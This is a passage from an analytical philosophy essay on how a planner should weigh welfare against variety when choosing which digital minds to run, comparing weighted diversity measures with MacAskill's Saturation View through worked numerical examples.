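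The mistake would reduce weighted diversity only slightly, because weighted diversity hardly changes near the threshold. At z = 0.7 in the table, running the second type at its best share raises it by only 0.01%. But that doesn't justify ignoring the question if it matters for some other reason whether a particular kind of mind ever exists.

The weights also remove the guarantee for family trees. Without them, the artificial mind A and the emulations B and C all stay in the mix, and C gets 25.8%. With them, C drops out once its welfare falls to 84% of that of A and B, and the best mix is then half A and half B. An emulation that is somewhat lonelier than its near-duplicate would therefore not run at all.

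A planner who cares about welfare may welcome this result, since running B in place of C gives almost the same variety and a better life. But the weighted mix does not maximize average welfare. Two types with nothing in common and welfare levels of 1 and 0.5 get shares of 2/3 and 1/3, for an average of 0.83. Running only the better-off type would raise the average to 1 but lose the variety.

### What the welfare numbers have to be like

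The construction uses ratios of welfare, so the planner needs a zero point that makes "twice as well off" meaningful. Two researchers could agree on which of two minds is better off, and by how many units, but place zero differently, so that one scores the minds at 1 and 0.5 and the other at 2 and 1.5. The worse-off mind drops out at a similarity of 0.707 on the first scale and 0.866 on the second. At a similarity of 0.8, the first researcher would run only the better-off mind, while the second would run both.

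The planner also chooses how strongly welfare should count. Dividing each entry in the table by the square root of r_i r_j makes the best shares of wholly dissimilar types proportional to their welfare, which matches the example in the paper. Dividing by r_i r_j would also keep the table symmetric, so the theorem would still apply. The share of a dissimilar type with half the welfare would then fall from 33% to 20%, and the similarity threshold for dropping a near-duplicate with half the welfare would fall from 0.707 to 0.5. How strongly welfare counts is a value judgement that the theorem doesn't settle, like the choice of the scale t for distances.

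Every r_i must be positive. If any r_i is zero, the formula divides by zero. Leinster defines his value measures only for zero or positive values. In these measures, at order 2, one instance of a type with zero value makes the value of the whole population zero, however many others there are and however well they fare.

Negative welfare is more dangerous because the formula can fail without any visible sign. If one type has positive welfare and another negative, the planner would have to take the square root of a negative number, so the problem would be noticeable. But if every type has negative welfare, each product r_i r_j is positive and the results would look normal. For two dissimilar minds with welfare −1 and −2, the formula would assign two thirds of the population to the one that suffers more.

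The planner therefore needs a separate rule for lives not worth living, such as removing those types first. This rule earlier caused an abrupt change in the mix, but the weights remove it. In the example with two contented minds, the third mind gets 42% if it is equally well off and 25% if it has half their welfare. Its share reaches zero once its welfare falls to about 1.8% of theirs, while its life is still worth living. A small error about whether a life's welfare is just above or just below zero would therefore not change the mix.

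However, a rule that only removes types can't weigh suffering against anything else. It would exclude a type with slightly negative welfare even if no other type were like it, and it gives the planner no way to compare two populations that already contain such minds.

The weights also don't determine the total number of minds, since weighted diversity still depends only on the shares. Doubling every mind's welfare would double weighted diversity, but doubling the number of minds with the shares fixed would leave it unchanged. The planner would need a theory that counts totals to have a reason to run more minds.

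## Is variety among minds valuable in itself?

A planner who looks for the most diverse mix of minds assumes that variety is worth having, but most theories of what makes a population good give it no weight. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates this with two imaginary worlds in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from joint work with Christian Tarsney. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives that differ in almost every respect, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of individuals, but each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety and lives the same life.

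MacAskill finds Variety better. But Homogeneity has more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality, so a theory built from any of these will prefer it. Two principles that most theories accept also lead there:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for none, then the first world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

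Suppose Variety contains only three minds, with welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. If the second and third minds rise to 10 and nothing else about them changes, the resulting world is better than Variety, by Pareto. Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the first mind, also has three minds at 10, so it is equally as good as the resulting world, by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

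Anyone who prefers Variety has to give up Pareto, Anonymity, or both. MacAskill restricts both principles to cases in which variety stays the same, but restricting Anonymity would be enough to stop this argument. The first step, which relies on Pareto, doesn't change what kind of mind anyone is, so someone who values variety can accept it. The second step relies on Anonymity to treat three different minds as interchangeable with three copies. Pareto conflicts with valuing variety in other cases, where the same individuals would exist either way but could have more varied lives with lower welfare.

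### From cheap copies to monoculture

Human societies have never faced a pure choice between variety and welfare, because institutions that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off. A creator of digital minds could face that choice. As MacAskill points out, they could search for the design that produces the most welfare from given resources, copy it perfectly and run it in enormous numbers.

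Suppose a planner has enough computing power for 1,000 minds. Each type A mind has a welfare of 1.01, and each type B mind has a welfare of 1. Running only A gives a total welfare of 1,010, while an even split gives 1,005. Each B that runs in place of an A lowers the total by 0.01, so the population with the highest total contains no B, although B is only 1% worse off. A planner who cares about average welfare gets the same answer, and one who cares about equality has no reason to object, since all the copies are equally well off. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Copies also cost less than new emulations, as Kent points out, which makes the problem worse.

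The planner's choice of what to copy depends on what makes a life go well. In a comment on MacAskill's follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a reader suggests that a good life may require relationships with people unlike oneself. If so, the planner would have to copy whole communities, and the reader doubts that many copies of an improved Earth would be clearly worse than a more varied universe.

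### Copied colonies

*Valuing Diversity* (Livermore 2024, *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*) presents a case about whole communities. A society sends ships full of frozen embryos to other stars, where each ship's embryos will become a colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries twins of the same million embryos. This is cheaper, so the society can build more ships. Under the Unique Plan, every ship carries different embryos, but there are fewer colonies and less total well-being.

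Livermore sets aside two practical reasons for choosing the Unique Plan. A disaster is less likely to destroy every colony if the colonies differ, so he assumes the Identical Plan produces more colonies even after allowing for this. Colonists might also think less of their own projects if they knew near-copies were pursuing the same ones elsewhere, so he assumes they don't mind. He thinks one reason remains, which is that lives under the Unique Plan are more varied.

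Livermore uses the term "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different", for the view that a world is better, other things equal, if the experiences in it are more varied. Only experience counts, so variety in genomes or landscapes matters only through its effects on what someone feels. Livermore compares variety to equality. An egalitarian cares how well-being is spread over people, and a heteric welfarist also cares how it is spread over kinds of experience. Both care about facts about the whole population that no member needs to notice. He adds that variety gives us some reason to create artificial minds with new kinds of experience, though the risks may outweigh it.

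Livermore suggests measuring variety with an index based on the work of the economist Martin Weitzman. As he describes it, we start with any member of the population, find the member closest to it and write down the distance. Then we find the member closest to either of those two, and so on until we have included everyone. The sum of the distances is the diversity.

A copy is at distance 0, so it adds nothing, which is what a critic of monoculture would want. But the index also ignores shares. A billion copies of one mind and a single instance of another score the same as half a billion of each. The planner could therefore run one instance of every type, fill the remaining machines with the best-off type and lose no variety by this measure. The index can also fall when a type is added. The three specialists from earlier, at distance 2d from one another, score 4d. With the generalist at distance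 d from each of them, the score is 3d. (Livermore does not discuss either consequence.)

### Is variety only useful?

People who doubt that variety has value in itself can explain its appeal in other ways. Variety helps a society explore, learn and avoid mistakes, so we may have come to treat it as good in itself. Or we may want a varied future because we are unsure what is valuable, and a mixture is more likely to include some of it. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for both.

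That answer repeats the intuition without showing that the explanations are wrong. Livermore's colonies are a better test of the first explanation, because he gives the practical advantage to the Identical Plan. Even so, we may be unable to set aside a well-founded suspicion of uniform populations for the sake of a story.

The second explanation is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty alone is not a reason to hedge. Suppose type A has a 60% chance of having a welfare of 1 and type B has a 50% chance, independently, and each otherwise has a welfare of 0. Running only A gives an expected average of 0.6, and an even split gives 0.55. The split halves the risk of a future with zero welfare, from 40% to 20%, but this justifies it only if the planner would accept a lower expected value to reduce that risk. The reason to hedge would also disappear once the planner knew which types had welfare,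 so it can't explain a preference for a mixture of two types known to be good.

*Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, a group that funds technologists, makes a more ambitious claim for the usefulness of variety, that it is the condition under which value comes into being. Wilhelm von Humboldt thought that people need varied situations to develop their powers, and John Stuart Mill thought that societies learn which lives are worth living by letting people try different ones. The essay draws on Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict the growth of our own knowledge. On this view, no theorist can work out the best future in advance, because the people whose discoveries would settle the question haven't lived yet.

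This is a serious objection to setting the shares of minds permanently from a similarity table. But it doesn't tell a creator of digital minds what to run, and a creator who makes no deliberate choice may run whatever is cheapest to copy. Free choice might not produce variety either. MacAskill points out that if many beings each looked for the best life, they might all settle on the same one, even if each chose well. If they valued variety, they would need to agree to live differently from one another.

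### The moment that never happens

MacAskill also has arguments for variety that don't depend on its usefulness. He asks us to imagine a moment of love or creative insight far more wonderful than anything humanity has yet experienced, and another moment that is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. The imagined world consists of the better moment repeated almost endlessly, and the first never happens. MacAskill feels that this is a tremendous loss.

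If we share the feeling, it supports less variety than he wants. One instance of the missing moment would repair the omission, and the planner could use all the remaining resources for copies of the better moment. So the feeling supports giving a type some share above zero, but it doesn't determine how large that share should be.

The same limit applies to an older idea that MacAskill cites, the principle of plenitude. According to this principle, a good and all-powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile being, not only the best kind. MacAskill finds versions of it in Plato, Plotinus, Aquinas and Leibniz. The historian Arthur Lovejoy named it in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Leibniz's *Theodicy* (1710) comes close to describing a monoculture. He thought that multiplying one thing, however noble, is a kind of poverty, and so it would be unreasonable to fill a library with a thousand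 well-bound copies of Virgil.

An all-powerful God can create lesser kinds of beings without giving anything up, because there is always room for more of the best kind, but a planner with limited computing power has to leave out an instance of the best kind to make room. The principle of plenitude suggests that lesser kinds are worth creating when nothing has to be given up for them, and someone who only adds up welfare can accept that too.

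### Variety within a life

MacAskill thinks most of us, given an extremely long life, would choose many different wonderful experiences over repeating our best possible one for ever, even with a guarantee that we would never be bored. If variety is good within a life, he argues, it should count for something across lives. He connects the two through a test used by the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, which judges a world by how good it would be for you to live through every life in it.

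The result of this test may depend on what you would remember. If you forgot each life before the next began, the thousandth repetition would feel as fresh as the first. A warm bath is still worth having if you have forgotten the last one. But a mathematician who proves a theorem, forgets it and proves it again seems to have achieved less than one who proves two theorems. So the analogy is more convincing for what minds discover and create than for simple pleasures.

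Variety within lives can also conflict with variety between them. In an example from Livermore, three people have three experiences each, of kinds X, Y and Z.

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each kind of experience occurs three times in both worlds. If the types are kinds of experience with nothing in common, both worlds have a diversity of 3. If the types are whole lives, and the similarity of two lives is the fraction of experiences they share, then Right World has a diversity of 1 and Left World has a diversity of 1.42 at order 2. (Livermore makes this comparison using Weitzman's index.) But Betty and Caleb have more varied lives in Right World, so someone who values variety within a life could prefer Right World, even though everybody's life there is the same.

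Livermore prefers to count lives because it is hard to separate one experience from the rest of a person's life. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. He says that if his theory counted lives, it could favour a small benefit to people with very unusual lives over a larger benefit to worse-off people with more common lives.

### Statues, explorers and other problems

MacAskill suggests that a kind of life or experience may have special value when it is realised at all, with copies adding less and less. Similarly, Michelangelo's *David* seems to be worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth.

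But these examples have other explanations. Michelangelo carved the original, while a replica only reproduces his work, and the first explorers had no route to follow. If a planner started a million identical minds at the same moment, none of them would be the original or the first. Copying a mind also differs from copying a statue, because a replica is good for the people who look at it, who may have seen enough replicas, while a copied mind has a life that is good for the copy. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects that if your well-being counts for less because others have already had the same kind, it no longer matters for your own sake.

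MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps to solve other problems in population ethics. If only total welfare matters, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A tiny chance of a large enough amount of welfare is also better than the certainty of a very good outcome, which philosophers call fanaticism. If each additional life of a similar kind adds less value than the one before, and the total value of such lives has a limit, then adding more of them can't always make up for their low quality or for a tiny chance that they will exist.

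But any theory that puts an upper limit on value avoids fanaticism, whether or not it values variety. And to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill needs the further assumption that lives barely worth living can realise only a limited part of the possible variety. A comment on the forum summary of *The Saturation View* gives a counterexample, a population of unique, complex lives that are each barely worth living because very good and very bad experiences almost cancel out. MacAskill concedes in his draft that if experiences are what count, his view ranks a large enough population of such "rollercoaster" lives above one of excellent lives, though he doesn't find that repugnant.

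Livermore more modestly suggests that people who recoil from a huge population of barely good lives may be picturing identical ones, and that they might object less if the lives were as varied as those in the smaller, better-off population it is compared with. But he accepts that heteric welfarism might also prefer a large and wildly varied population in which every life is barely worth living, so valuing variety can lead to its own repugnant conclusion.

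### Better for whom?

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replies that he claimed only that Variety has a better pattern of value, not that it is better for each person. He adds that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any intrinsic value in art, knowledge or the natural environment. This is a good reply to someone who believes in such values, but Thornley's objection remains strong for anyone who thinks only welfare matters.

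MacAskill also offers a reply to the second group. If you choose a varied life over endless repetitions of your best moment, some moments are less good than they could have been, but your choice wrongs no one. Many utilitarians think the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental. If they are right, we could treat all beings as parts of one collective life and judge that life as a whole. MacAskill doesn't want to rely heavily on this idea, and most people who care about welfare would find it harder to believe than the Pareto principle.

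*The Reified Referent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Thornley's objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms. In one world, the first person has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. All the experiences are equally good, and neither person learns that the other exists. The post argues that anyone who prefers the first world is imagining an observer who can see into both rooms, and is counting that observer's taste as if the observer were real.

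The post considers whether this objection proves too much, since nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. It answers that a sum only adds up what people feel, whereas a preference for variety discounts someone's joy because of a relation that nobody feels. A reader responds that adding is also a choice made from outside, because we could instead take an average or give priority to the worst off. That response puts variety in the same position as equality, which also depends on comparing people who may never meet. It shows that an objection to all unfelt patterns would rule out much more than variety, though it doesn't show that variety matters.

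The objection has less force when the planner is deciding which minds to create. The Pareto principle compares worlds that contain the same individuals. If the planner runs the first instance of B instead of another copy of A, a different mind exists, and nobody has a worse life than they would otherwise have had. In a related example from Livermore, doctors can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Variety favours the small group, but equal respect might forbid the doctors to act on that. If they were instead allocating a scarce fertility treatment, Livermore thinks variety might win, because the choice would affect existing people less and have more effect on who comes to exist.

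### The worry about suffering

*The Reified Referent* gives more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness, and raises the concern that valuing variety could make suffering worse. A population whose members swing between misery and bliss has a wider range of experience than one whose members are calmly content, even if total welfare is the same. A planner who wanted more variety might therefore create more extreme suffering as well as more extreme happiness.

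If every kind of experience counts towards variety, valuing variety could favour replacing someone's good but common life with a life of unusual suffering. Livermore rejects that version of his view for this reason. He counts only variety among positive experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. MacAskill leaves open how to treat variety in suffering, but in his theory an experience's type does not depend on how good or bad it is, so changes in welfare alone would not add variety.

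A practical risk remains even if the planner adopts one of these versions. The minds that would add the most variety are the ones least like any we know, so it would be hardest to tell whether they were suffering. A planner who created a new kind of mind for its unfamiliar joys could instead cause a kind of pain that we might not recognize.

### Are identical minds one experience or many?

Someone might also discount copies without valuing variety. A commenter discussing *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who care less about copies believe that two identical minds share a single experience, or that they have two experiences which together are worth less than twice as much as one.

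In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same state produce one experience or two. He calls the first view Unification and the second Duplication. He defends Duplication, partly because Unification implies that making exact copies of a brain already in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to making as many copies as you liked.

Unification is even harder to accept if the universe is infinite. Every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly exist somewhere already, so nothing we did could add any pain or pleasure to the world. We would also lose our reason to trust scientific measurements, which is that correct readings are much more common than mistaken ones. Under Unification, each possible experience of taking a reading would occur exactly once, whether the reading was right or wrong. Bostrom found only one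 defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who used it to argue that there is only one person in all conscious life.

The next table shows how much a second happy mind adds under each view. The lower two rows follow a comparison by MacAskill.

| View | The second mind is an exact copy | The second mind differs in one trivial detail |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication, adding up welfare | As much as the first | As much as the first |
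| Unification, adding up welfare | Nothing | As much as the first |
| Diminishing value for similar minds | Almost as much as the first | Almost as much as the first |

Under Unification, exact copies of a life add no value, but the planner could get around this by changing the colour of one background object in each life. The best future would then be an enormous number of almost identical lives, which is hardly different from the monoculture that MacAskill wanted to avoid. If similar minds instead have diminishing value, both exact and inexact copies add less as they accumulate, so a trivial change makes almost no difference.

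Unification would also apply to fewer digital minds than it first seems. Bostrom notes that two computers running the same mind in the same virtual world, from the same starting point, would stay identical. But if the planner runs two instances of one type and gives them different conversations, their experiences soon differ, so both count even under Unification.

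## What would a planner that counts both welfare and variety run?

The Saturation View is a theory of how good a population is. It holds that value rises with total welfare, but more slowly when the welfare comes from similar experiences. MacAskill published a first draft through Forethought in April 2026. He had dropped an earlier version, which discounted welfare by similarity, because he thought it had serious problems. According to Forethought's newsletter, the full paper with Tarsney is still in progress, so the details may change.

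### From welfare to value

MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with a lamp over each point. An experience sends current to the lamp at its own point and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby. The more current a lamp already has, the less extra current brightens it, and its brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total light on the wheel.

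The formal version has five parts:

1. **A space of types.** Each point is a qualitative kind of experience, defined by features such as its emotional tone, complexity and content. Welfare is not part of the type. A distance d gives how unlike two types are, and a measure μ gives the size of each region.
2. **Intensity.** An experience of type t with welfare u adds u to the intensity at t. At another point s it adds u × κ(d(t, s)/R(u)), where κ falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at the edge of the experience's reach, R(u). The reach can grow with welfare.
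3. **Saturation.** A function φ turns intensity into illumination. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly and approaches 1.
4. **Caps.** C(s) is the most value that the point s can contribute. The caps over the whole space have a finite total.
5. **Adding up.** The same steps, applied separately to experiences with negative welfare, give a negative intensity I⁻ alongside the positive intensity I⁺. The value of a world w is then

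V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

MacAskill adds two conditions. The first is that no single type can light the whole space, however many copies of it exist. The second, which he calls low-welfare confinement, is that barely positive experiences, whatever their number and arrangement, cannot achieve as much value as better ones can. He needs the second condition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

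### Nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the view with a toy model of nine types in a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for experiences with welfare close to zero, which contribute only to that cell. An experience in any other cell spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a corner type covers four cells and a type in the middle of a side covers six. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(1 + x), and every cell has a cap of 1.

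One of his examples has two experiences of a red type, with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with welfare 6 and a turquoise one with welfare −4. Suppose red is in a corner, purple is next to it on a side and turquoise is in another corner. Red adds 2 to each of four cells, and purple adds 1 to each of six, including those four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and two have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, for a total illumination of 4. Turquoise gives four cells a negative illumination of 0.5 each, or 2 in total. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

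A monoculture can cover at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies the planner runs. The value of a varied population can approach 9. A population of barely positive experiences covers only the centre cell, so its value stays below 1.

But a planner doesn't need all the types to approach 9. The types in the middle of two opposite sides together reach every cell. Suppose the planner has 24 units of welfare to distribute and every type costs the same per unit. MacAskill doesn't make this comparison, but his rules give these values:

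| Types run, in equal amounts | Value |
|---|---|
| One corner | 3.43 |
| One side | 4.80 |
| Four corners | 6.26 |
| All eight outer types | 6.38 |
| Two opposite sides | 6.40 |
| Four sides | 6.47 |

The planner does best by running only the four side types, whatever the total welfare. The corner cells are the darkest, and a side type sends a third of its light to them, while a corner type sends only a quarter. Corner types also send more of their light to the centre, which is the brightest cell. The planner therefore leaves out all four corner types, although each would add value if including it took nothing away from the side types.

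Maximizing diversity on the same grid gives the opposite result. If touching cells have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0, the maximum diversity is the size of the largest group in which no two types touch, which is the four corners. The best mix gives each corner a quarter of the population and leaves out the sides, because a side type resembles more of the others.

The corner types lose under the Saturation View only because the grid's border cuts off part of their reach, and MacAskill says a realistic space would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. But the example shows that two planners who both value variety and agree on which types are alike may run no types in common.

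### Totals instead of shares

The two approaches differ in what they measure as well as in what they select.

| | Maximum diversity | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|
| What counts about the population | The share of each type | The total welfare in and around each type |
| Doubling a population of good lives, type by type | Changes nothing | Raises value, but less than doubles it |
| A mind's welfare | Ignored | Determines how much light it adds |
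| Adding a mind with a good life | Can lower diversity | Raises value |
| The best mix | The same at every order q | Changes with the budget and with φ |

The fourth row shows the sharpest contrast for near-duplicates and for minds like the generalist. Adding the generalist can lower diversity even if all the specialists remain. Under the Saturation View, a new good experience can't lower the total by making existing ones worth less, because it adds intensity and φ always rises with intensity. The planner can still give a type nothing, but only because it has a better use for the resources.

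### What a limited budget leaves out

Suppose that each unit of resources spent on type A produces 1 unit of welfare. A′ is a near-duplicate in the same cell and produces 0.9 units, while B also produces 0.9 but is in another cell. To keep the example simple, no light spills from one cell to the other. (This example is not MacAskill's, though it uses his φ(x) = x/(1 + x).)

The planner never runs A′, because any resources it would need would add more light to the same cell if used to run A.

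B depends on the budget. With x units spent on A and y on B, the value is

x/(1 + x) + 0.9y/(1 + 0.9y)

The planner does best by giving its first resources to A. When A already has x, a small additional amount adds value at a rate of 1/(1 + x)², while the first small amount given to B adds value at a rate of 0.9. The rate for A falls below 0.9 once the budget passes about 0.054, and B then becomes the better choice for the next small amount.

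| Budget | Spent on A | Spent on B | Value of the mix | Value of A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.62 | 0.90 |

At a budget of 9, both cells are well lit, and the planner spends slightly more on B than on A because B is less efficient and needs more resources to reach a similar brightness.

A total utilitarian would spend everything on A at any budget. A planner that maximized diversity without welfare weights would keep A, A′ and B as long as A and A′ were not perfectly similar and were equally similar to B. A planner following the Saturation View would drop A′, the worse near-duplicate, and keep B, which is worse than A but different, much as a planner maximizing welfare-weighted diversity would.

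That result depends on A′ lighting nothing of its own. Suppose instead that A and A′ each light an area of size 1 and share 95% of it. The planner then starts running A′ once the budget passes about 1.6. At a budget of 9, A gets 2.8, A′ gets 1.8 and B gets 4.4. The 5% that only A′ can light is worth little, but it stays dark unless A′ runs, while the rest is already bright. So whether the planner runs a near-duplicate can depend on how finely the map separates types.

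The shape of φ also matters. MacAskill prefers what he calls soft saturation, in which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until a region contains a great many similar experiences. He suggests

φ(x) = x/(1 + x^k)^(1/k)

and notes that with k = 10 this is still linear to within about one part in 10,000 at half the upper limit. In the example, B would then have to wait until the budget reached about 0.79 and A's cell was 79% full. With x/(1 + x), the cell is only 5% full when B starts. Soft saturation makes the theory agree with total utilitarianism in ordinary cases, but it also lets a monoculture grow much larger before variety begins to count.

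### Experiences come first

By default, the Saturation View counts experiences, although the types discussed so far could also have been kinds of mind. Because one mind has many experiences, the planner has to ask which ones each mind would have.

Suppose one specialist spends its life on mathematics, another on music and a third on negotiation, while three identical generalists each divide their lives equally among all three. If both populations have the same types of experience, with the same total welfare from each type, they are equally good. A population of identical minds can therefore be as good as a varied one if each mind has a varied life. Livermore's Left World and Right World are also equally good, because they contain the same experiences arranged into different lives.

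This assumes that a generalist at the piano feels what a specialist feels. If a lifetime of music changes how a chord feels, specialists have experiences that generalists can't have, and the planner has a reason to run both. The planner could also vary the lives of one type of mind by giving its copies different surroundings, which may be easier than designing new minds.

In his responses to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill concludes that a future full of joyful and very different lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or descended from human ones. Most possible experiences may be ones that only very unfamiliar minds could have. If so, emulating a thousand different people might add fewer new kinds of experience than creating a few digital minds that aren't modelled on any person.

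MacAskill also considers counting whole lives, or combining experiences into lives and then lives into a total, with saturation at both stages. Either would again give the planner a direct reason to vary the minds themselves.

### Rare pleasures and common bliss

MacAskill prefers to count experiences partly so that the theory doesn't favour people with unusual lives, but it then favours people with unusual experiences. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects that, under such a theory, giving one person a single sweet of a completely new kind could be better than giving countless people lives of bliss, if bliss of that kind is already common enough.

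The toy model's φ shows how large the effect can be. If a cell already has an intensity of 999, another 1,000 units of welfare raise its illumination from 0.999 to 0.9995, a gain of 0.0005. In an empty cell, 0.001 units raise it by almost 0.001. The second benefit is a million times smaller but counts for twice as much. (This ignores light that spills between cells.)

Soft saturation makes such cases rarer, since they arise only when cells are close to full. It can't rule them out, because any φ with an upper limit eventually becomes almost flat.

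Vitalik, another commenter, raised a related worry about inequality. If a billion people have equally good, similar lives, the planner might give an extra unit of resources to one of them, making that person the first tycoon. MacAskill accepts in the Forethought responses that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's experiences differ in kind and not just in how good they are. Among populations with the same variety, inequality never makes the world better, and it would make the world worse if φ applied to welfare weighted toward the worse off.

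That reply answers the objection that the view favours inequality for its own sake. It is less help to the people who are passed over because many others feel the same things they do.

### Minds elsewhere

The value of a new experience also depends on experiences the planner doesn't affect. Philosophers call a theory separable if adding the same unaffected people to two populations never changes which one is better, and the Saturation View is not separable. The usual objection to non-separable theories is that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians, for example, shouldn't affect which people we create now. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* makes a version of this objection to another non-separable theory, one based on averages.

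In the budget example, suppose a distant civilization has already produced 9 units of welfare in A's cell. A planner with a budget of 9 would spend all of it on B. If A's cell had started empty, the planner would have spent almost half of it on A. The planner's own resources and options are the same in both cases, and the planner may have no way to find out which case is real.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has to accept something like this, because whether a mind adds variety depends on what else exists. He also cites a result by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard assumptions, the only separable theories are total utilitarianism and its close relatives, which subtract a fixed amount of welfare for each life.

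He argues that the violation is mild. If two populations light separate regions, their values add up, so aliens don't change the value of our experiences unless theirs resemble ours. He proposes that each experience lights only a tiny part of the space, so small populations would rarely overlap. If perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new.

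The first reply is convincing, but the second helps a planner of digital minds less than it helps most people. Digital minds are easy to copy, so a planner could create populations large enough for overlap to matter. Other civilizations that searched for the best mind might find similar designs and copy them in similar numbers.

Small additions are easier to handle. With everything else fixed, a little extra welfare in a cell is worth that welfare times the slope of φ at the cell's intensity. If φ(x) = x/(1 + x), a little welfare added to an empty cell is worth about 100 times as much as the same amount added to a cell with an intensity of 9. The planner can then add up the extra welfare, weighting each cell by its slope. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues more generally that, under certain circumstances, many non-additive theories have the same implications as some additive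 one.

An infinite universe creates a harder problem. A reader of the Forethought responses points out that if every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, every region is full and nothing the planner does can add value. In the draft, MacAskill grants that we may live in such a world. He considers accepting this result, but leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. One more good experience would then make the world better by an infinitely small amount. This lets the planner rank actions, but only to break ties between worlds whose ordinary values are equal.

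### Is there a reason for a ceiling?

Variety could matter even if value has no upper limit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why illumination should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives each addition less value than the last but rises without limit. MacAskill doesn't address this question in his published responses.

The choice of value function hardly matters in the budget example. If the value of a cell were ln(1 + x), where x is its intensity, the planner would spend 4.56 on A and 4.44 on B, compared with 4.41 and 4.59 under the bounded function. B gets about half the budget either way, so diminishing returns are enough to prevent a monoculture.

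The ceiling matters in extreme cases. If all nine cells of the grid have an intensity of 99, the world is worth 8.91 under the bounded function, and no number of barely positive experiences in the centre can be worth more than 1. Under the logarithm, the same world is worth 9 × ln(100), or about 41.4. The centre cell alone reaches that value at an intensity of about 10^18, which takes 10^21 experiences with a welfare of 0.001 each. The logarithm therefore brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, though only with an enormous population.

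The same is true of gambles. Suppose V_max is the upper limit on value and a certain outcome has value V(B). Then the planner should never give up that outcome for a gamble that offers a better one with probability below V(B)/V_max and nothing otherwise. Without the limit, a large enough prize could make up for any chance, however small. But the limit also makes the planner very cautious when its world is already close to it. A planner with a world worth 8.91 out of 9 would refuse a 98% chance of any better world if the other 2% meant an empty world.

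In the draft, MacAskill says the bound has some independent motivation because the space to be covered is finite. But if value grows logarithmically at each point, even a finite space has no maximum, so the bound also needs a limit at each point. For that limit, he relies on the intuition that no number of copies of one good experience could be better than some very good and varied world. A planner who doesn't share that intuition could keep diminishing returns and drop the limit, but would need another answer to the Repugnant Conclusion and to fanaticism.

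### Who draws the map?

The planner also has to decide which types exist, how far apart they are and how much each region can contribute. MacAskill says we can treat these as mathematical structures chosen to produce a plausible theory, whether or not they match an independent notion of similarity. Cosmos Institute objects that if theorists choose these structures to fit their own intuitions, the formula will return the results they want.

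The objection is strongest for low-welfare confinement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought responses suggests that the number of distinct experiences may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If so, 10^20 barely good lives could differ enough from one another to outweigh 10^7 excellent ones.

MacAskill's first defence is that only variety worth having counts, and that our rejection of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence that barely good experiences have little of it. This openly fits the map to a moral judgement, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects that judgement. His second defence is that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, have no barely good form, while others, such as a bike ride, can be anywhere from wonderful to almost worthless. This defence doesn't depend on rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, but it doesn't show how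 much of the space barely good experiences can cover.

The similarity table in the maximum-diversity theorem has the same weakness, since changing a score can return a type to the best mix or remove it. The Saturation View requires more such choices, because the planner has to set the reach of each experience, the caps and φ as well as the distances. No theorem makes the best mix independent of any of them.

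### What to do about suffering

The hardest choice is how to count negative welfare. MacAskill compares two hells with equal numbers of people. In Diverse Hell, each person suffers a different torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. Uniform Hell contains only copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. If suffering saturates as happiness does, Diverse Hell can be worse, even though Uniform Hell contains more suffering.

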